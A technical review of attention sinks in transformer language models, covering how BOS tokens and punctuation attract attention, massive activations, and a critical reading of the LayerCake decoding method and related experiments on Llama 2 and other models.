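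*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) compared left-only models trained with and without a BOS token at the start of every text. Models trained with the token scored 91% on a measure of first-token sinks, but when it was missing at test time, their score fell close to zero and their predictions became much worse. Models trained without it formed a sink on whatever token came first and scored 65%. A BOS token therefore strengthens attention to the first position but is not necessary for it, which fits GPT-2's behaviour on plain sentences.

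Reading direction also affects which tokens attract attention. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) isolated this effect in two-layer networks, using artificial data in which position carried no information. When tokens could attend only to the left, the sink formed on the first token. When all positions could see the first few tokens, a sink formed on each of them. In BERT, all positions can see every token, so a marker in the middle or at the end can attract as much attention as one at the start.

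Models with left-only attention can still have sinks on punctuation. Ruscio and colleagues looked for heads that specialise in a single token. In Llama 3.2, such heads always attended to the start marker, but in Qwen 2.5, another left-only model, the comma was their most common target. The researchers attribute the difference to how the models encode position. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) classes BERT's attention to [CLS] and [SEP] as the same phenomenon as the sinks in left-only models, where full stops and line breaks also often become sinks.

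The effect of the training objective is harder to isolate, because models that predict hidden tokens usually also attend in both directions. BERT is also trained to decide from the final [CLS] vector whether the second part of the input really followed the first. In the last layer, [CLS] spreads its attention about as widely as if it divided it evenly over 49 tokens, which would help it collect information for this decision. Many of GPT-2's deep heads likewise suit its objective, because they attend to words that help predict the next token.

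Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, studied three more recent models that generate text by filling in masked tokens over many steps, with attention in both directions. LLaDA-8B, trained this way from the start, forms sinks on full stops, commas, spaces and end markers, much as BERT does. Dream-7B began as a left-to-right model, and its sinks depend mainly on position, often starting at the rightmost masked token and moving left as the text is filled in. This suggests that the effects of left-to-right training can persist after a model begins attending in both directions. MMaDA-8B, which continues LLaDA's training with images as well as text, has no clear sinks in most layers, and Rulli and colleagues suspect that its different training data are responsible. Reading direction and training objective therefore do not fully determine which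 tokens a model attends to.

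## Llama 2 and similar models: punctuation in early layers, content words in the middle

Zhu, Wu and colleagues found that punctuation receives the most attention in Llama 2's early layers while developing *LayerCake*, a method for making a model's answers more factually accurate without retraining it. They published the method in July 2025. They measured attention by token type to decide which weights to disturb, and inferred where semantic reasoning takes place from those measurements and the effects of the disturbances.

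### Attention from the first answer token

Zhu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. They measured the average share of attention that the first answer token gave to each token type, and used these averages to divide the model's 32 layers into four stages.

| Layers | What the attention curves show | Name of the stage |
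|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Punctuation, including the BOS token, receives the most | Structural encoding |
| 5–16 | Content words gain | Semantic grounding |
| 17–27 | Content words decline | Semantic consolidation |
| 28–31 | Content words rise again | Final prediction |

Function words stay low at every depth. The names in the last column are interpretations. The curves themselves show only which tokens received attention.

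The question about Japan's most popular sport follows this pattern, but its heatmap also shows strong attention to BOS in nearly every layer. The question has only one punctuation mark, and most TruthfulQA questions are similarly short, so BOS probably accounts for most of the early lead of "punctuation". Zhu and colleagues give no version of the curves without BOS, even in the appendix, so the published results don't show how much attention question marks and commas receive in layers 0 to 4.

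Judging by earlier work on the same model, BOS presumably keeps a large share of attention well past layer 4, and content words gain attention alongside it rather than replacing it. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that the first few tokens receive much higher attention scores than the rest in most layers of Llama 2, in both the 7-billion and 70-billion versions. Kobyzev and colleagues summarise that paper's results across layers as local attention in the lower layers and growing attention to the initial tokens in deeper ones. Zhu and colleagues likewise describe the attention sink as strengthening during their first stage.

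The contrast between content and function words is better supported. The question about Japan has four of each, and the BOS token cannot explain why attention to content words rises in the middle layers while attention to function words stays flat.

### Blocking one token type at a time

To test whether these weights matter, Zhu and colleagues blocked attention to punctuation in the early layers and to content words in the middle layers for the question about Japan. The model's answer changed from "Baseball" to "Sumo". They applied both blocks at once, so we can't tell from this example which one changed the answer.

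Zhu and colleagues ran a larger test on HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 examples in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. They blocked each token type separately, one stage at a time, by setting its attention scores to minus infinity, which moves its share of attention to the remaining tokens. Accuracy fell most when they blocked tokens in the early layers. Blocking punctuation reduced accuracy more than blocking the other types, and blocking function words had very little effect.

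This ranking is hard to interpret because blocking different token types removes very different amounts of attention. In the invented row of weights used earlier, BOS receives 0.70, the question mark 0.04, content words 0.20 and function words 0.06. Blocking punctuation, which here includes BOS, removes 74% of the attention and multiplies every other weight by 3.8. Blocking content words multiplies the other weights by 1.25, and blocking function words multiplies them by 1.06. Punctuation would therefore look most important and function words least important even if every unit of attention mattered equally. A fairer test would remove the same share of attention from each type, or from tokens chosen at random. Zhu and colleagues suspected that the damage from blocking punctuation might come from disrupting the sink on BOS, but they did not block BOS separately.

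### The decoding method

*LayerCake* puts this damage to use through contrastive decoding. The model makes one prediction normally and another with some attention blocked, and the method favours tokens that lose probability when the attention is blocked:

$$p(x)\propto\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x)^{1+\alpha}}{p_{\text{damaged}}(x)}$$

Here $x$ is a candidate for the next token, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the original prediction counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model gives "Sumo" 0.45, "Baseball" 0.40 and "Soccer" 0.15, while the damaged model gives them 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. With $\alpha=1$, the formula gives "Baseball" 0.71, "Sumo" 0.19 and "Soccer" 0.10. "Baseball" overtakes "Sumo" because the damage made "Sumo" much more likely.

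The method uses two damaged versions of the model. One blocks punctuation tokens in layers 0 to 4 whose weight exceeds a threshold, set at 0.1 in the main experiments. The other blocks all content words in any of layers 5 to 16 where their combined share exceeds 0.05. The method computes a contrast with each version and averages the two sets of log-probability scores.

Zhu and colleagues blocked attention to punctuation in the early layers to push extra attention onto content words, which they expected to produce errors related to the question. If the block helps, we cannot tell from the experiment whether the cause is the missing attention to punctuation or the extra attention to content words.

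TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version has three scores. MC1 is the percentage of questions for which the model ranks the best true answer above every false one. MC2 is the true answers' share of the total probability given to all the listed answers. MC3 is the average percentage of a question's true answers that the model ranks above every false one. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B, including those for two earlier methods, DoLa and SLED. DoLa contrasts the final layer's prediction with an earlier layer's, and SLED adjusts the output according to how predictions change across layers.

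| Method | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding ("greedy") | 34.18 | 60.44 | 32.62 |
| DoLa | 33.42 | 64.22 | 31.30 |
| SLED | 35.06 | 63.87 | 32.65 |
| LayerCake | 37.72 | 66.72 | 38.12 |

The method also improved Llama 2 7B's accuracy on HellaSwag from 75.68% to 80.28%, and it raised MC1 by 4.31 points on Llama 2 13B and by 5.45 on Llama 3 8B. Zhu and colleagues show the attention curves only for Llama 2 7B, so the results on the other two models do not replicate those curves. The method uses the same layer ranges for Llama 3 8B, and layers 5 to 25 as the middle stage for Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers.

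The gain on Llama 2 7B is modest in absolute terms. Assuming the multiple-choice set has 790 questions, the score rose from 270 correct answers to 298. Zhu and colleagues report 817 questions, but their main MC1 scores match fractions of 790. *PruneCD* (2025), a related method that contrasts a model with a copy that is missing some layers, also uses 790 questions.

### Does each token type belong to its stage?

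If punctuation mattered mainly in the early layers and content words mainly in the middle, each block should work best in its own range of layers. Zhu and colleagues tested this by using a single block in one range of layers for the contrast. Each column of the table gives the scores for one range.

| Measure | Blocked tokens | 0–4 | 5–16 | 17–27 | 28–31 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
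| MC1 | Punctuation | 36.20 | 32.25 | 24.18 | 25.82 | 29.75 |
| MC1 | Content words | 31.01 | 37.72 | 29.49 | 29.24 | 33.67 |
| MC2 | Punctuation | 66.93 | 64.15 | 59.71 | 57.08 | 62.22 |
| MC2 | Content words | 60.10 | 62.87 | 50.85 | 47.21 | 64.38 |
| MC3 | Punctuation | 36.89 | 35.54 | 30.87 | 29.10 | 30.18 |
| MC3 | Content words | 32.80 | 37.26 | 27.58 | 25.33 | 34.55 |

The MC1 scores support the pairing. Blocking punctuation works better in layers 0 to 4, and blocking content words works better in layers 5 to 16. When the types are swapped, both scores fall below ordinary decoding, which is the best evidence in the study that token type and depth interact. The MC3 scores favor the same token type in each of these two stages, although the gap in the middle layers is under two points. But on MC2, blocking punctuation works better in all four stages, including the one that Zhu and colleagues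 assign to content words.

Combining the two blocks adds little. Compared with the better single block on each measure, the full method scores the same on MC1, 0.21 points lower on MC2 and 0.86 points higher on MC3. If the two blocks disturbed separate stages of reasoning, one might expect using both to help more.

The punctuation threshold also affects the results. At a threshold of 0.5, the method can block at most one token in each row of weights, because two weights in the same row can't both exceed one half. That token is almost certainly BOS. MC1 is still 37.97 at this setting, but MC2 drops to 58.41, below the score for ordinary decoding.

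Part of the effect of blocking content words comes from words in the answer generated so far, which the method also blocks by default. When Zhu and colleagues restricted the middle-layer block to the question, MC1 hardly changed, at 37.60, but MC2 fell from 62.87 to 56.97, again below ordinary decoding. The gain on MC3 was about half as large. The attention curves cover only the tokens of the question, so they don't show this part of the effect.

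### Why a decoding gain does not locate meaning

Contrastive decoding works whenever the damage makes false answers relatively more likely, even if the damaged layers aren't the ones that process meaning. Blocking content words in layers 5 to 16 would do the same harm if earlier layers had already computed what "Japan" refers to and these layers only retrieved the result.

MC2 is especially weak evidence because it can rise without any change in how the model ranks the answers. If a true answer is $e$ times as likely as the only false one, MC2 is 73%. Doubling the log-probabilities makes the true answer $e^2$ times as likely as the false one and raises MC2 to 88%, while MC1 and MC3 stay the same. The exponent $1+\alpha$ in the formula can have this kind of effect. On Llama 2 7B, DoLa raised MC2 by almost four points but lowered MC1 and MC3.

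Methods based on opposite hypotheses can also produce similar gains, so testing only one can make its hypothesis look confirmed. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, changed how DoLa picks the earlier layer for its contrast. One rule picked the layer with the most widely spread attention, on the hypothesis that broad attention marks a useful layer. Another picked the layer with the most concentrated attention, on the opposite hypothesis. On the original LLaMA 7B, ordinary decoding scored 25.3 on MC1 and 40.4 on MC2. The first rule raised these scores to 34.0 and 55.4, and the second to 33.4 and 62.8. The two rules gave even closer results on LLaMA 13B.

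Random noise is a more direct control. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined three methods meant to stop models from mentioning objects that are not in the images they describe. Each method contrasts the normal prediction with one from a disturbed input or forward pass. When they replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar size, the captions scored as well or better. Inside the model, one method's correction scored only 0.523 at separating false "yes" answers from true ones, where chance is 0.5. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had already matched the gains of such methods with adjustments unrelated to the errors.

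Only part of this criticism applies to *LayerCake*. Much of the improvement in image captions came from a filter that made random sampling behave more like greedy decoding, but Zhu and colleagues already used greedy decoding as their baseline. The noise control does apply, and *LayerCake* did not include it. The paper also did not test blocking an equal share of attention to randomly chosen tokens, which would have shown whether the token types matter for the gain.

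It is also unclear whether such gains persist in models trained to follow instructions. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) used another model to judge Llama 3 8B Instruct's written answers to TruthfulQA. Sun did not test *LayerCake*, but the best of seven DoLa settings scored one point below greedy decoding on 200 questions, and another contrastive method scored two points below it on 100 questions. These differences are within the noise, since the greedy score ranged from 58% to 61% over three runs of 100 questions.

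### Llama-style models with altered attention

Kobyzev and colleagues regarded heavy attention to special tokens and punctuation as noise, and trained models designed to reduce it by changing the attention calculation. Their three main models share Llama 2's architecture, with 1.2 billion parameters, 22 layers and 32 heads. They trained each on 128 billion tokens.

The first model uses ordinary attention. The second is a Differential Transformer, a design that Ye and colleagues published in 2025. Each of its heads computes two sets of weights and subtracts one from the other:

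$$a=\text{softmax}(s^{(1)})-\lambda\,\text{softmax}(s^{(2)})$$

The two score vectors $s^{(1)}$ and $s^{(2)}$ come from separate queries and keys, and the model learns the factor $\lambda$. If both sets of weights give BOS 0.7 and $\lambda$ is 0.8, its final weight is 0.14. If the second set gives BOS 0.9 instead, its final weight is −0.02, and the head subtracts a little of BOS's value vector. In smaller versions of this model, with 125 million parameters, on average 41% of the heads' weights on BOS were negative.

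The third model is the Integral Transformer, the design that Kobyzev and colleagues propose. It averages eight sets of scores before a single softmax:

$$a=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}s^{(k)}\right)$$

Random fluctuations in the scores partly cancel out, and every weight stays positive. To keep the model the same size, each set uses queries and keys of 8 numbers instead of 64.

The model with ordinary attention gave special tokens and punctuation more attention than any other group of tokens, and gave words less attention than the other two models did. The Differential Transformer shifted a lot of attention to words. The Integral Transformer mostly fell between the other two. In both altered designs, heads in the same layer also varied more in the types of token they attended to than in the ordinary model.

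Like *LayerCake*, Kobyzev and colleagues find that markers and punctuation receive a large share of the attention, but they do not describe this as limited to early layers. The two sets of curves cannot be compared directly because the studies measured attention from different positions and scaled it differently. Both studies also group BOS with punctuation, so neither shows how much attention punctuation receives on its own.

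On eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, ordinary attention averaged 47.2%, the Differential Transformer 47.6% and the Integral Transformer 48.9%. The Differential Transformer shifted the most attention to words but gained only 0.4 points, so more attention to words did not consistently produce better answers. Kobyzev and colleagues infer that some attention to special tokens is useful and should be kept.

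The differences are small, however, and each average comes from one trained model. Two benchmarks, OpenBookQA and MMLU, account for more than half of the Integral Transformer's gain. On MMLU, which has four options per question, the Integral Transformer scored 26.9% and the ordinary model 23.1%, while guessing would give about 25%. The designs also differ in ways other than how they treat token types, so the shift toward words may not be the cause of a better score.

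The main altered models use the new attention only in their upper half, with ordinary attention below. In tests with 125 million parameters, an Integral Transformer averaged 40.6% when altered in the upper half and 39.0% when altered in the lower half, compared with 39.8% for ordinary attention. Ordinary attention seems worth keeping in the lower layers, which fits the heavy damage that early blocks caused in Llama 2. The experiment does not show that attention to punctuation is the reason, because the new design changes the weights on every token.

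### Evidence from newer models

Studies of newer models have used related measures instead of repeating the curves from Llama 2. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured attention entropy by layer. In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, entropy was 0.91 in layer 3, equivalent to attention spread evenly over 2.5 tokens. It rose to 2.25 in layer 8 (9.5 tokens) and fell to 1.02 in layer 14. If the middle layers of Llama 2 behave in the same way, content words may gain attention there partly because less of it is concentrated on BOS. The rise and fall in entropy is not general, however. In OPT-1.3B, which also attends only to the left, entropy fell steadily from 3.91 near the start to 0.79 near the end.

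Dangal and Shakya also raised attention to function tokens (articles, common prepositions and punctuation marks) by adding a constant to their attention scores in every head and layer. The strongest setting increased attention to such tokens five positions back by 16 to 24%. This did not make the models better overall at using context. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no reliable improvement, while OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones. Llama 3.2 3B got worse, but that result comes from only two runs. Because the change applied to all layers at once, the experiment cannot rule out a benefit from raising attention only in the early layers.

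*What Layers When* (2025) comes closer to comparing token types by layer. It added learned gates to Llama 3.2 1B that control how much each attention or feed-forward step adds at a given token, so that the model can skip steps that contribute little. BOS and punctuation had very high gate values in all layers. Function words had lower values than content words, particularly in later layers. The gates measure how much processing a token's own position receives, rather than how much attention other positions give it. Still, the results are consistent with the low rank of function words in Llama 2, and they don't suggest that punctuation matters only in early layers.

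The role of punctuation also varies between model families. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, intervened on punctuation tokens layer by layer. In several layers of GPT-2, these tokens were necessary and sufficient to preserve the model's performance. This was much less true in DeepSeek and not true at all in Gemma. Even if Llama 2 has a stage of "structural encoding" at punctuation, we would therefore need separate evidence that any other model has one.

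Heavy attention may not mark the positions where a text's content is available. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify a text's topic from the vector at a single position in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The classifiers did no better than chance at the positions that received the most attention. The positions where they succeeded received roughly a thousandth as much.

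*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) examined the geometry of token vectors rather than attention. In early layers, a geometric property of a token's vector predicted whether it was a function or a content token, with a correlation of up to 0.8 that weakened with depth. The pattern held in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama. Early layers therefore already distinguish the two kinds of token, even though Llama 2's attention in those layers goes mostly to BOS and punctuation. The paper also reports signs of semantic processing in late layers rather than middle ones.

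Shuffling the words of each question could test whether the Llama 2 curves reflect the processing of meaning. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* used gradients to estimate how much each position contributes to the next-word prediction at each layer of four models, including Llama 3 8B. Shuffling the words of a text hardly changed the profile of importance by position, with correlations above 0.99, so those profiles do not depend on sentence meaning. Nobody has published the same test for the *LayerCake* curves. If content words gained just as much attention in the middle layers after shuffling, the rise could not be a sign that the model was reasoning about the question's meaning.

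## Why first tokens and punctuation attract attention

The BOS token and the first full stop can become attention sinks because of how the network processes them. The term comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), in which Xiao and colleagues tried to run language models on conversations of unlimited length. To save memory, they stored the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, but predictions became much worse as soon as the first tokens of the text were dropped. On a long book, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower is better) of 5,158 when it kept the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

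The first four words of a book can hardly matter enough thousands of words later to explain the attention they receive. When Xiao and colleagues replaced them with four line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60. They concluded that heads put unneeded attention on the first tokens because softmax weights must sum to 1. Deleting a token with a weight of 0.7 multiplies every other weight by about 3.3, which produces weights that never occurred in training.

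Later studies found the same concentration in other models. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the first token receives 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of attention went to the BOS token on a typical prompt in the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters).

Xiao and colleagues suggested that the first tokens become sinks because all later tokens can attend to them. This explains why the first tokens are convenient sinks, but not how a head distinguishes them from other tokens or why a full stop in the middle of a text can also be a sink.

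### How a few huge numbers create a sink

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that sinks carry extreme values in the residual stream. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, a typical coordinate is about 0.2 in size. At the first token, and at the first full stop or line break, two of the 4,096 coordinates reach hundreds or thousands. These massive activations occur in the same two coordinates in every text.

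Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced them to a single feed-forward step, block 4 of 64. In Llama models, a feed-forward step multiplies its input $\tilde h$ by two matrices, passes one result through a function called SiLU, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and combines them with a third matrix:

$$F(\tilde h)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot W_{\text{up}}\tilde h\big)$$

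For the tokens that become sinks, SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged, so each output coordinate is a sum of products of two linear functions of $\tilde h$. In the few coordinates that become huge, a single direction $s$ dominates this sum:

$$F_k(\tilde h)\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is a large constant for coordinate $k$, $d$ is the number of coordinates (4,096), and $\theta$ is the angle between the input and $s$. The model first normalises the input to length $\sqrt d$. The value of $d\cos^2\theta$ is about 1 on average for an input pointing in a random direction, and 4,096 for one pointing exactly along $s$. A token whose vector lines up with $s$ therefore gets an output thousands of times larger than other tokens do. The affected coordinates share almost the same direction $s$, so they become huge together and in a fixed ratio.

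The residual stream is a running sum, so these values remain in it. Later steps add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates, until block 62 adds values about as large as the original ones but with the opposite sign.

Before each attention step, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. The table shows the effect of this rescaling on the four largest values that Sun, Chen and colleagues reported for one layer of Llama 2 7B. The calculation uses absolute values, omits the model's learned scaling factors, and sets all other coordinates to 0.2. It also rests on the assumption that the two largest values belong to one token and the next two to another.

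| Token | Two special coordinates before | After | Other coordinates before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sink | 2,622 and 1,547 | 55.1 and 32.5 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Second sink | 802 and 477 | 55.0 and 32.7 | 0.2 | 0.014 |
| Ordinary token | 0.2 and 0.2 | 1 and 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

The two sinks differ by a factor of three before the rescaling and are almost identical after it. The rescaling shrinks the coordinates that distinguish one word from another almost to nothing. A head therefore computes nearly the same key for every sink in every text, and it can learn queries that match this key. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in heads with a strong sink, queries lie closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. Other heads in the same model have queries closer to the ordinary keys and attend according to the words.

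A sink can receive most of the attention without a very high score. Sun, Chen and colleagues observed that scores between ordinary tokens are often negative in these layers, while scores for sinks are slightly positive. If a sink scores 1 and each of 20 other tokens scores −3, the sink receives 73% of the attention. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that a sink's key vector is shorter than those of other tokens. The sink's higher score therefore comes from the small angle between its key and the query.

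Experiments on trained models support this chain of causes. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) removed the feed-forward output that creates the large values at the BOS token of Llama 3 8B, and the share of heads with a sink on BOS fell from 85–100% to zero. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) located the large values in the second of the model's 32 layers. The researchers set to zero the five rows that contribute most to those values in each of two input matrices, about 0.0005% of the model's parameters, and average accuracy on five benchmarks dropped from 73.0% to 39.4%. When they kept those rows and deleted all the others in the two matrices, accuracy was still 71.0%.

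The massive activations are almost constant across texts. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four in Llama 2 7B to zero, accuracy fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set them to their averages over other texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The model needs these activations, but they carry hardly any information about the text.

### Why the first token qualifies

A token becomes a sink if its vector points along $s$ when it reaches the amplifying step. In a left-only model, the first token can attend only to itself, so each head returns the token's own value vector. Attention then multiplies the token's vector by one fixed matrix, which training can adjust to turn the vector towards $s$. Later tokens instead receive a mixture of value vectors that changes from text to text.

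Almost any token develops massive activations when it comes first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each of Llama 2's 32,000 vocabulary items in the first position, and 31,887 of them did so. The proportion was at least 98% in all seven models they tested. Most exceptions were rare characters whose vectors had barely changed during training.

In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a token becomes a sink if it attends only to itself. They removed the BOS token and forced the 16th token of ordinary texts to give itself an attention weight of 1 in every head and layer. The table shows the share of heads that gave this token an average weight above 0.3.

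| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 74% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia 1B | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 4% | 15% |

Changing the position information in the first token's key, by contrast, did not substantially weaken the sink in any of the five models.

Texts of one repeated word produce the same effect without any change to the weights. The average of identical value vectors is that same vector, so every position gets the output it would get by attending only to itself. Kiya and colleagues found massive activations at every position of such texts in Llama 3.2 3B. These activations disappeared after a different word appeared. The result was consistent in three of the five models, but depended on the choice of words in Mistral and Pythia. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that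 repeated words attract about as much attention as the first token of a normal sentence. It also reports that the first attention step separates first tokens from all others.

The first-position sink depends on the BOS token in some models but not in others. In Llama 2 7B, 93% of heads have a sink on the first position whether or not a BOS token is there. Kiya and colleagues measured 98% in Mistral 7B with the token and 3% without it. According to Xiao and colleagues, Llama 2's developers added BOS tokens before cutting the training text into chunks of equal length, so most chunks began with a random word. This may explain why the sink in Llama 2 depends on position.

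Moving the BOS token to a later position has given conflicting results for Llama 2. Oh and colleagues classed it among the models whose attention sink depends on the first position rather than on the BOS token. But Kiya and colleagues found that a BOS token in 16th position became a sink in 76% of Llama 2's heads, in addition to the sink on the first token.

GPT-2 produces the same result through a different mechanism. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) studies the smallest version, which adds a learned position vector to each token's vector and a constant to every query. The first feed-forward step turns the vector for position 1 into large values that match this constant. In layers 4 to 11, the first token received 56% of the attention. Its share dropped to 2% when it was given the second token's position vector, while deleting the first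 token's own vector had no effect. Llama 2 has neither the position vectors nor the query constant, so an explanation found in one model family may not hold in another, even when their attention graphs look alike.

### How full stops and line breaks become sinks

Full stops and line breaks can attend to earlier words, but in early layers they attend mostly to themselves. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute this to the learned scaling factors in the model's normalisation steps. The vectors of these tokens point in almost the same direction as the scaling factors, so they come out of the first normalisation steps unusually long. Many early heads then give the token a high weight on itself, whatever precedes it. This makes it resemble a first token. Its attention output is close to a fixed transformation of its own vector, which points it towards $s$, and the amplifying step then enlarges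 it.

This does not explain why only the first full stop or line break becomes a sink in Llama 2 7B, since later ones have the same vectors. Other models differ, and Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted models into three groups by where massive activations occur.

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | Llama 2 13B, GPT-2, MPT |
| First token and the first full stop or line break | Llama 2 7B |
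| First token, several punctuation marks and line breaks, and some words such as "and" and "of" | Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon 40B, Phi-2 |

The three sizes of Llama 2 fall into three different groups, so a graph of attention to punctuation in the 7B model is a poor guide to the other two sizes. In the 70B model, some function words are sinks too, so function words might receive a larger share of attention than they do in the 7B model.

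Whether Mistral 7B attends heavily to a full stop depends on whether a researcher has added a BOS token to the text. Without one, the model has its massive activations at the first full stop, not at the first word. Oh and colleagues found that adding a BOS token at the start moves them from the full stop to that token. When they inserted it after the full stop instead, both tokens had massive activations.

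In Llama 2 7B, a text without full stops or line breaks has massive activations only at its first token. If a prompt is one short question that ends in a question mark and has no line breaks, the BOS token would therefore be its only sink of this kind.

### Where sinks begin and end in Llama 2

Converted to a common scale, the depths that studies of Llama 2 7B report agree closely.

| Event | Blocks (1–64) | Layers from 1 | Layers from 0 |
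|---|---|---|---|
| Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens | 1 and 3 | 1–2 | 0–1 |
| A feed-forward step creates the massive activations | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Attention concentrates on the sinks | from 5 | from 3 | from 2 |
| A feed-forward step cancels the massive activations | 62 | 31 | 30 |

The first row comes from Xiao and colleagues, who averaged attention scores over 256 sentences of 16 tokens each. The third row combines their result with a finding by Sun, Chen and colleagues that attention was concentrated on the two tokens with massive activations.

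This timetable differs from the first stage in *LayerCake*, where punctuation (including BOS) stops receiving the most attention at layer 4. In layers 0 and 1, a question mark can receive attention because it is close to the attending position. From layer 2, the BOS token is an attention sink, and the massive activations that make it one last until layer 30.

Larger models show a similar pattern. Oh and colleagues found that the large values first appear in layer 4 of 80 in Llama 3 70B and in layer 6 of 126 in Llama 3.1 405B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that they first appear in block 14 of 72 in Qwen3 8B, which is the feed-forward step of the seventh layer.

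Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used this pattern to propose a theory of processing in three phases. Under this theory, heads mix information from many tokens in the first 20% of layers. From 20% to 85%, sinks largely stop the mixing and the model "compresses" its representations. In the last layers, attention becomes local and the model refines its prediction. For a 32-layer model, the middle phase covers roughly the layers in which *LayerCake* placed semantic grounding and consolidation. *LayerCake* thus describes the model as gathering meaning from content words in layers where, under this theory, little information moves between tokens.

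The evidence for an attention sink in the middle layers is strong. In six models, the share of heads with a sink on the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token rises to nearly 100% when that token's massive activations appear. The layer where this happens is fixed for each model, although the strength of the sink varies with the prompt.

The evidence for compression is weaker. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stack the vectors of all tokens into a matrix and measure how far a single direction dominates it. They prove that one direction must dominate when the BOS vector is far longer than the rest. In a text of 100 tokens, a BOS vector 1,000 times as long as the others would account for 99.99% of the matrix's total squared length, even if the other 99 vectors kept all their detail. A high score therefore shows that the BOS vector has become very large, but gives little evidence about whether the model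 has condensed the meaning of the words.

### Secondary sinks

Some sinks form in much later layers. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for tokens whose vectors come to point in almost the same direction as the BOS token's. In long mathematical reasoning texts processed by DeepSeek-14B, they found tokens that behave normally up to layer 22 and then become sinks, including one at position 1,120 and another at position 9,530. These secondary sinks are mostly tokens with little meaning of their own, and they receive less attention than BOS.

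A feed-forward step also creates secondary sinks. At layer 22, it turns several different input directions into the direction of the BOS vector. These tokens already form a separate group by layer 19, so earlier layers have largely determined which tokens will change. Secondary sinks last between 2 and 22 layers, and they last longer when the feed-forward step that creates them has a larger output.

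Wong and colleagues examined 11 model families and found secondary sinks in only some of them, mainly in the Qwen line. These sinks are weak or absent in small base models and become more common after training on mathematics, as a comparison of Qwen2 with Qwen2-Math shows. Llama 2 7B Chat has several sinks, but all of them appear early and persist.

In DeepSeek-14B, attention to BOS falls to its lowest in the middle layers, where the secondary sinks appear, and then rises again. Wong and colleagues suggest that the secondary sinks compensate for the weakened BOS sink, but the overlap in layers does not establish this.

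Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, by contrast, report that the sink on BOS stays strong throughout the middle layers. The two findings may be compatible because the measures differ. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure the percentage of heads that give BOS an average weight of at least 0.3, while Wong and colleagues average the weight itself. If every head lowered its weight on BOS from 0.9 to 0.5, the percentage would stay at 100% but the average would fall by almost half. The models and text lengths also differ.

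### How a weaker sink raises the share of content words

Because attention weights sum to 1, a weaker BOS sink in the middle layers would increase the share of content words even if heads had no new preference for them. Lowering a sink's score by only 1.25 can reduce its weight from 0.70 to 0.40, which doubles the total weight on all other tokens.

This remains possible for Llama 2, because Wong and colleagues studied the valley in other models. The flat curve for function words suggests that it isn't the full explanation, but if their share is low, an increase from 3% to 6% is easy to miss on a graph. Plotting the content words' share with all sinks excluded would show whether heads give these words more attention relative to the other remaining tokens. This requires only the attention weights that such a study has already collected.

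In models with secondary sinks, the attention that BOS loses may go to other uninformative tokens instead of content words. A researcher who excludes only BOS from the calculation would then see attention to punctuation or function words rise in the middle layers.

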